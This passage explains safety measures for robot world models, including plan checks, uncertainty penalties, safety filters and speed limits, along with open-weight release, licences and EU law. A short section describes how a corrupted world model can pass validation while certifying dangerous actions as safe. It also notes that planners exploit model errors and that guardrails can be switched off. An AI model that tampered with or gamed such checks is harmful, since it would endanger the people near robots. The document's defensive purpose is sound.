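In a task that requires moving through a door in a wall, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds of search and fell to 39% after 30, even though the predicted cost kept falling. After 60 rounds, the success rate was 28%. In seven of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems an earlier plan had solved. The other six lost at most 8%, so longer planning is not always harmful. These failures were missed goals in simulation, not accidents.

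Restricting the planner to the range of actions in the training data reduced the share of lost problems from 52% to 37% in the wall task. In a task with a cube, the share stayed at 16%, because the bad plans combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted. The model's predictions for these plans looked as realistic as those for good plans, so they couldn't be used to tell the two apart.

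Tian and colleagues had more success with a small inverse dynamics model, which infers the total movement from each pair of predicted states. The planner penalizes plans whose commands don't add up to that movement. This raised success in the wall task from 39% to 76% and added at most 3.1% to planning time.

### Penalizing uncertain predictions

Another defence makes a plan less attractive when the model is unsure of the result. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replaced the reward r with a penalized reward:

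r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

Here s is the state, a is the action, u estimates the model's error, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They proved that if u is never smaller than the true error, and λ is set accordingly, a policy's average total penalized reward in the model can't exceed its average total reward in reality. A policy that scores well after the penalty would therefore also perform well in reality. In practice nobody can verify that u is never smaller than the true error, and they used a heuristic estimate.

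*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the usual estimate, which is the disagreement within an ensemble. The developer trains several models on the same task, starting from different random parameters, and compares their predictions. With B models f₁ to f_B and an average prediction f̄, a simple measure is

u(s, a) = √( (1/B) · Σ ‖f_b(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖² )

Suppose five models predict that a gentle push will slide a cup 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 cm. Their disagreement u is about 0.6 cm. For a harder push they predict 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 cm, and u is about 5.7 cm. If the reward is 10 for the gentle push and 12 for the harder one, and λ is 1 per centimetre, the penalized rewards are 9.4 and 6.3, so the planner chooses the gentle push.

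The penalty can be too weak or too strong. In *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025), a weak penalty produced walking policies that did well in imagined rollouts but collided or failed to walk when tested outside the model. When the penalty's weight, λ, was 2 or more, the robot often just stood in place. A value of 1 worked. A policy trained on recordings from a physical ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, was also run on that robot. This test shows that the method can work on hardware, but it doesn't measure how many accidents the penalty prevents.

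The models in an ensemble can also agree on a wrong prediction. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, trained three predictors for a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block. When they made the floor slippery, the error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times its previous value, while disagreement fell to 0.77 times. Changing the lighting, which has no effect on the physics, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did.

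They traced this to a flaw all three predictors shared. The predictors used the block's position in past frames but ignored how it had responded to earlier pushes, which would reveal a slippery floor. Adding more predictors of the same design therefore probably wouldn't help. A simpler signal, the difference between the predicted and the observed next frame, did roughly double on the slippery floor, but the robot can compute it only after it has acted.

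### Learned safety costs

An uncertainty penalty discourages unfamiliar actions, including harmless ones, and has no effect on a dangerous action whose result the model predicts with confidence. A safety cost instead penalizes the danger itself. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, trained a Dreamer world model to predict such a cost alongside the reward. The planner then solves

maximize J_R subject to J_C ≤ b

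where J_R is the expected total reward, J_C is the expected total cost, and b is the limit. One version draws many action sequences, discards those whose predicted cost is over the limit, and chooses among the rest by reward. If too few remain, it ranks all of them by cost alone. The method achieved nearly zero cost on various tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, a simulated benchmark.

The cost is still a prediction, so a hand missing from the model's state doesn't raise it. Wang and colleagues also warn that a cost based only on collisions leaves out spills, dropped objects and excessive force. A limit on the average cost can also permit rare disasters. If a serious injury has a cost of 10 and happens once in 1,000 episodes, the average cost per episode is 0.01, which satisfies a limit of 0.01.

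### Filters that override an action

A safety filter checks each action just before the robot executes it and switches to a backup policy if the action looks dangerous. Some filters use a value V, the smallest safety margin the robot would have from a given state onward if it acted as safely as possible. A negative V means failure is unavoidable.

Developers can learn V from rollouts in a world model, but then V inherits the model's errors. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, correct for this using errors the robot has just observed. At each step, their filter compares the latent the model predicted with the latent computed from the new camera image. It uses recent differences to set a radius q, which has an upper limit, and then calculates

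V̄ = min V(z) over all z with ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ q

where ẑ is the next predicted latent. The filter therefore assumes the worst state within a distance q of the prediction. When recent predictions have been accurate, q is small and the filter seldom interferes.

They tested the filter on a physical Franka arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. A run failed if the tomato landed outside the bin. Across 480 runs, they compared four filters by replaying movements that had originally succeeded or failed. When the camera images arrived late, the new filter prevented twice as many failures as the best alternative. When the tomato suddenly jerked out of the dustpan, a filter based on ensemble disagreement also worked well.

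Because the arm replayed recorded movements, the experiment doesn't show how a policy would continue after an intervention. In a simulated task with a vase, where the policy did continue, the new filter reduced failures but left more episodes unfinished after deliberate changes to the model's timing or observations. Cao and Bansal also prove a limit on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, but not on how often accidents happen.

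The filter would probably react too late to the hidden hand. While the hand is behind the box, the predicted and observed images match, so there is no error to make the filter more cautious.

### Limits that don't depend on the model

A robot can also have limits on speed and force that apply whatever the world model predicts. If an arm moves at speed v, takes time t to react and brakes with deceleration k, it travels

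d = v · t + v² / (2k)

before it stops. At 0.5 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared, d is 15 cm. The arm therefore hits a hand that appears 12 cm away. At half the speed, d is about 6 cm and the arm stops in time. If it did hit the hand, it would have a quarter of the kinetic energy.

A force limit works after contact. A controller stops or reverses the motors when they meet more resistance than the limit allows, so it doesn't need to detect a hand. Both kinds of limit are most useful when their sensors and software are separate from the planner's. Wang and colleagues point out that a safeguard that relies on the planner's camera images or internal state can fail at the same time as the planner.

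The argument for these limits is based on mechanics rather than on experiments with world models, and the limits don't prevent every accident. A robot that stays within a force limit can still pour hot coffee on someone, and a sudden stop can make it drop what it is carrying.

The table shows where researchers have tested the defences that do rely on learned models. The last three rows come from the survey.

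| Defence | Test | Physical robot? |
|---|---|---|
| Checking plans with inverse dynamics | Navigation and moving objects | No |
| Penalty for ensemble disagreement | Walking | Yes, four-legged robot |
| Learned safety cost (SafeDreamer) | Safety-Gymnasium | No |
| Filter using observed errors | Tipping a tomato into a bin | Yes, arm replaying recorded movements |
| Filter that keeps the robot within a defined safe set (SafeDPA) | Driving under unfamiliar disturbances | Yes, radio-controlled car |
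| Separate recovery policy (Recovery RL) | Avoiding obstacles | Yes |
| Alarm based on prediction errors | Detecting unexpected forces | Yes, quadcopter, but detection only |

### Deliberate tampering

An attacker could also introduce errors on purpose. Wang and colleagues note that a corrupted model can still fit its validation data while misleading the robot that uses it, so good average accuracy doesn't rule out failures in situations the attacker has chosen. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, add that a corrupted model can pass its errors on to policies trained on its output. They are particularly concerned about world models used as safety checkers, because a confident wrong prediction can make a dangerous action appear certified as safe, which they call a "predictive safety illusion". A speed or force limit outside the model still applies,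 unless the attacker has changed it too.

### Rehearsing dangerous situations

World models can also make robots safer by letting developers see what a policy would do near a person's hand without risking an injury. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team tried this in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) with Veo 2, a closed video generator. They trained it further on robot recordings to predict four camera views from a sequence of planned robot poses.

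To create dangerous scenes, the team generated images of a robot's table paired with instructions. An AI critic kept only scenes with a hazard that the robot could recognize from the image and the instruction together. The instruction also had to leave something open, such as which bottle to pick up or where to put it down. The team then ran a policy in each scene inside the video model.

In one scene, the robot was told "Quick, grab the red block!" and its gripper touched a person's hand on the way to the block. In another, the robot closed a laptop with a pair of scissors still on it, which could break the screen. The team rebuilt these scenes with real props, and the physical robot behaved in the same unsafe ways.

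The team also ran more than 1,600 real trials with a two-armed robot, but these measured task success, not safety. In ordinary scenes, the simulator ranked eight versions of the policy accurately. Its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones, the opposite of what optimism bias would produce. For a single policy, it also correctly predicted that an unfamiliar object would reduce success more than a new background would, and that a new background would reduce it more than extra toys on the table.

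The simulated episodes lasted only eight seconds, and people had to score them. The model still simulated contact with small objects unreliably, and in one video an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

The hardware check confirms that the simulator can find real hazards, but the team doesn't report what share of them it finds. A predicted accident is useful even if the model is often wrong, because the developer can repeat the scene with a dummy hand and see whether the robot hits it. If the model predicts no accidents, that is weaker evidence, because it may miss them.

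## What does open release change about safe use?

Suppose a developer discovers that its world model stops tracking a person's hand as soon as a box hides it. One update corrects this for every customer if the model runs only on the developer's servers. When the weights are public, the developer can publish a corrected version, but the old one stays in use wherever nobody replaces it.

NVIDIA offers Cosmos 3 Nano both as a download and as a trial service. According to NVIDIA's *cosmos3-nano*, the company controls deployment, access, monitoring and rate limits in the trial service.

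| Question | Downloaded weights | NVIDIA's service |
|---|---|---|
| Who can test it? | Anyone with suitable hardware, including its internal activations | Users with access, through inputs and outputs |
| Who can change it? | Anyone | NVIDIA |
| Who can withdraw or patch it? | NVIDIA can publish a new version, but each user decides whether to install it | NVIDIA, for every user at once |
| Who sees incidents? | The deployer, and NVIDIA only if someone reports them | The deployer, while NVIDIA can monitor requests |
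| Who answers for harm? | NVIDIA makes users responsible for outputs and safe integration | The same |

The last row applies only as far as the law allows, but NVIDIA places the same responsibility on users of its service as on people who download the model. A developer that serves a model can do more to prevent harm than one that only releases it, but doesn't necessarily accept more of the blame. It may not learn about accidents either. NVIDIA could see that a customer requested a prediction for a certain arm movement, but not whether the robot then made that movement or hit anyone.

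### What outsiders gain from the weights

The best evidence for open release comes from tests that outsiders could not otherwise have run. Chen and colleagues could compare six public models fairly in WorldEcho because they could give each one the same further training. The closed models in WorldArena had to work from text prompts instead of the robot's actions, which made their scores harder to compare with the other models' scores.

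Outsiders can find faults in closed models too. Yang and colleagues found optimism bias in Kling 3.0 Omni without access to its weights. Open weights matter most for tests that need further training, access to internal activations, or inputs that a service doesn't accept. For example, NVIDIA's service accepts actions for cars and three single-gripper setups, while the downloadable model also accepts them for two-armed and humanoid robots.

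A downloaded model can also run without a network connection. Runway supports Praxis-1 on Jetson Thor, a computer small enough to fit on a robot. An arm moving at 0.5 metres per second travels 10 cm during a network delay of 0.2 seconds. A planner that depends on a server stops working if the connection fails. In its documentation for the served model, NVIDIA gives no guarantee of speed or availability and warns that a request may keep running after the customer's software stops waiting for it.

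Users don't need an open licence to run a model locally, though. NVIDIA also packages Cosmos 3 Nano as a container, a ready-made bundle of software that customers run on their own machines under separate terms.

Finally, a downloaded checkpoint stays the same until its owner changes it. If a policy succeeds in 80 of 100 rollouts in March and 60 of 100 in June, a developer who has kept the same checkpoint and settings can rule out a change to the world model. A customer of a service has to rely on the company to announce changes. But a fixed checkpoint also keeps its faults, and NVIDIA provides only limited maintenance for some of its older Cosmos repositories (NVIDIA, 2026).

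### What the developer can't undo

The model card for *Cosmos 3* Nano recorded 220,518 downloads in one month. One user can download the files many times, so the number of users may be lower. Withdrawing the model would still achieve little, because deleting the official page would not delete the copies already downloaded.

The same card linked to 13 fine-tuned versions, nine quantized versions and one merged model. Quantization rounds each parameter so that it can be stored in fewer bits. Nano's 16 billion parameters take up 32 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 8 gigabytes at four bits, so a quantized version fits on a cheaper computer. The rounding also changes the model's predictions. NVIDIA has tested only one 16-bit format, so NVIDIA's published results may not hold for the quantized versions.

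Fine-tuning can change a model in ways that affect safety. Further training improved the smaller DreamDojo's results on normal tasks in MiraBench but also raised its optimism bias, so a developer who had tested the original for this bias would need to test the fine-tuned version too.

Praxis-1 shows how readily people can adapt one checkpoint to different robots. Runway's partners have run it on a legged humanoid, a six-jointed industrial arm and a two-armed warehouse robot. After fine-tuning for Google's RT-1 robot, which was not in its training data, it succeeded in 80.0% of trials in a simulated test, compared with 52.4% for the original RT-1 policy. These figures measure how often the model completed its tasks, not whether it failed safely, and a speed that is safe for one of these robots may be dangerous for another. The partners began their work before Runway released the weights, so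 a company can allow this kind of adaptation without releasing its weights publicly.

If Nano does lose track of hidden hands, its fine-tuned versions may have the same defect. NVIDIA could warn the makers of the 13 listed versions, but it has no complete list of the people running them or of private versions. Liu and colleagues raise the related concern that a deliberately planted fault could survive fine-tuning. They infer this risk for world models from evidence on vision-language-action models.

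### What the supplied guardrails filter

Cosmos 3's guardrails are on by default, but people who download the model can turn them off with a setting that NVIDIA documents. Users of the service don't have this setting, and the images and videos the service generates also carry a watermark.

The guardrails check prompts with a keyword blocklist and a text classifier. NVIDIA's *Cosmos 1.0 Guardrail*, the model card for the original version, gives a dog playing with a ball as an example of an allowed prompt and a man wearing only socks as an example of a blocked one. A video classifier labels frames safe or unsafe, and a face filter pixelates any face larger than 20 × 20 pixels.

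The guardrails don't check physics. If a cup rises beside an empty gripper, each frame shows an ordinary cup and an ordinary gripper, so the video contains nothing for an offensive-content filter to reject. Turning the guardrails off doesn't make the predictions less accurate. It may make robot tests that involve people more realistic, because the guardrails blur faces.

Cosmos 3's reasoner can classify a video as physically plausible or implausible, and NVIDIA provides a recipe for training it further on this task. But users have to run this check separately. The automatic judges described earlier were also weakest on contact and support, which matter most for grasping.

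One of NVIDIA's safeguards relates more directly to robot safety. Before training, NVIDIA filtered out invalid action paths, physically implausible interactions and unsafe control sequences from the robot and driving data. This may make the model less likely to propose dangerous actions, but it may also leave the model with fewer examples of what those actions do, which it would need to predict an accident.

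### Weighing the marginal risk

The *marginal risk* of an open release is the harm expected with it minus the harm expected without it. Some harm is expected even without the release, because people could still misuse hosted models, physics simulators and weights that are already public. Someone who wants an unfiltered video generator gains little from another if a similar one is already available. For someone who wants to injure people with a robot, the robot is probably harder to get than the world model.

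For accidents, the comparison depends on how quickly people find a defect and how many of them install the correction. Suppose a served model has a defect that its developer finds after Tₛ months and corrects for everyone at once. With open weights, more people test the model and someone finds the defect after Tₒ months. A share u of users then update immediately and the rest never do. Over a period of H months, the average robot runs the defective model for

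- served: Tₛ months
- open: Tₒ + (1 − u)(H − Tₒ) months

With Tₛ = 12, Tₒ = 4 and H = 24, the served model exposes each robot to the defect for 12 months. The open model exposes robots for an average of 14 months if half the users update and 8 months if 80% do. Average exposure is the same for both models if 60% update.

Open release may also increase the number of robots. If it doubled the number in the 80% case, total exposure would be 16 months for every robot in the served case, compared with 12. But some of the additional robots might otherwise have run an older model with worse defects, so the comparison should include that difference too.

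These numbers are invented, and the studies described above measured neither discovery times nor update rates. In the formula, more testers reduce Tₒ, while the lack of a recall keeps u below 100%, so both sides can be partly right. The marginal risk is probably small when a new release resembles models that people can already download. It could be much larger for the first open model that developers trust to decide whether a movement near a person is safe.

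### What the licences require

NVIDIA released Cosmos-Predict2.5 under its own Open Model License and Cosmos 3 under the Linux Foundation's OpenMDW-1.1. Praxis-1 uses Apache 2.0, a common software licence. The first column of terms below follows the October 2025 version of NVIDIA's licence (NVIDIA, 2025).

| | NVIDIA Open Model License | OpenMDW-1.1 | Apache 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Rights end if the user weakens a guardrail without a similar one suited to the use | No condition | No condition |
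| Rules on use | NVIDIA's Trustworthy AI terms | None | None |
| Warranty | None | None | None |
| Provider's liability | Excluded, unless the law requires it | Excluded | Excluded, unless the law requires it |
| Claims by third parties | User must cover NVIDIA's costs | No such duty | Only if the user offers a warranty when passing the software on |
| Later changes to terms | NVIDIA may update them to meet legal requirements | No such right | No such right |

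The condition on safeguards disappeared in two steps. Under the January 2025 version of NVIDIA's licence, users who bypassed a guardrail lost their rights even if they replaced it. The October version allowed a suitable replacement, and OpenMDW has no such condition. This probably matters little for robot accidents, because the old condition covered limits contained in the model and did not require safeguards such as a speed limit on a robot arm. The guardrails supplied with Cosmos filter content.

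The guardrail is still under the January 2025 licence. On a plain reading, someone who switches it off in Cosmos 3 keeps the right to use Cosmos 3 and risks losing only the right to use the guardrail.

OpenMDW also drops the older licence's requirement that deployers cover NVIDIA's losses if, for example, a robot spills hot coffee on a visitor who then sues NVIDIA. However, it makes users solely responsible for investigating the model before they rely on it.

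OpenMDW-1.1 deliberately has no safety conditions. Dolan submitted the licence to the Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences, and affirmed that it meets the Open Source Definition (*For Approval*, 2026). That definition bars a licence from excluding fields of use, so a clause forbidding use on robots that work near people would disqualify it.

### The law in December 2026

These licences can't remove the legal rights of a visitor burned by the coffee, because the visitor never accepted them. In the European Union, the Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies, through national laws that implement it, to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was negligent.

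The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a robot and sells the robot is still liable for the software's defects, and it cannot use a contract to avoid liability to the injured person. It is less clear whether the exclusion protects NVIDIA, which gives Cosmos 3 away but sells the processors that run it.

The 2024 text of the EU's AI Act exempts AI systems under free and open-source licences unless someone puts them on the market or into service as high-risk systems, or they fall under the Act's bans or transparency rules. A robot maker therefore can't avoid the duties for a high-risk robot by choosing an open world model.

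Developers of open general-purpose models are also exempt from some documentation duties, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The exemption ends if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. A common estimate is six operations per parameter per token. For the generator of Cosmos 3 Super, with 32 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens of pretraining, this gives

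6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴

That is about a third of the threshold, without counting the computation Alibaba spent on the weights that NVIDIA started from.

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, the main duties for high-risk systems now begin in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendments mostly postponed the duties, so robot makers should not expect them to be much lighter.

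The EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A world model has a safety function if it blocks dangerous movements, but not if it only suggests how to grasp a cup. It is debatable whether a checkpoint still counts as self-evolving after training ends. Because the EU has since amended the AI Act, a robot maker needs the current text of both laws to tell which one governs a given safety component.

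ISO 10218, last revised in 2025, is a voluntary safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete installation, including the gripper, the objects it handles and the people nearby. The standard requires the company that installs the robot to assess the risks of the whole installation, whether the world model is open-weight or available only as a hosted service. The standard does not cover household robots.

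None of these laws and standards specifies how accurate a world model's predictions must be. The people who build and install the robot largely decide which tests to use.

### What a careful deployer can do

Before installing a model, the deployer can check where the files came from. The model's description isn't enough to tell. For example, a Hugging Face account other than NVIDIA's hosts a copy of NVIDIA's *Cosmos 1.0 Guardrail* with the same description. The copy may be harmless, but the deployer can't confirm that from its page.

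A deployer can confirm that a downloaded model is the file the developer released by comparing its *hash*, a short string computed from the file, with the developer's published hash. With a method such as SHA-256, changing even one parameter will almost certainly change the hash. The deployer can also record the hash and check it again before each installation. The accompanying software needs the same check, because one of NVIDIA's example configurations allows a server to run code supplied with the model. A matching hash doesn't rule out defects in the developer's original file.

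The deployer should also record the base model and every later change, including quantization. If someone reports a defect in Wan2.2 or Cosmos 3, the deployer can use this record to find which robots may be affected. NVIDIA can't see what happens on a robot that runs downloaded weights, so the deployer has to keep incident logs and report model faults to the developer.

Each fine-tuned or quantized version needs new tests on the robot that will use it. NVIDIA advises testing the parts and the complete system repeatedly, with data from the intended use. Results from the previous version can help testers decide what to test, but they don't count toward the new version's trials. If a robot completes 59 independent trials without an accident, the deployer can be 95% confident that the accident rate under those conditions is below 5%, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. A rate of 5% would be far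 too high for work near people, so 59 trials can catch common faults but can't establish that the robot is safe.

The tests should include actions that fail. The deployer can use an empty cup and a dummy hand, then loosen the grip, release the cup early, or send the arm behind a box that hides the hand. The deployer runs each action on the robot and gives the same action to the world model. Suppose the old version of the model showed success for three of 20 actions that failed on the robot, and the new version shows it for eight. The increase could be due to chance with so few actions, but it is a good reason to run more before installing the new version.

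The speed and force limits described in the previous section should be enforced where a fine-tune cannot change them. To check this, the deployer can clear the area around the robot, have the policy command a movement faster than the speed limit, and confirm that the arm does not exceed it. The deployer can then shut down the world model while the arm is moving and confirm that the arm stops safely.
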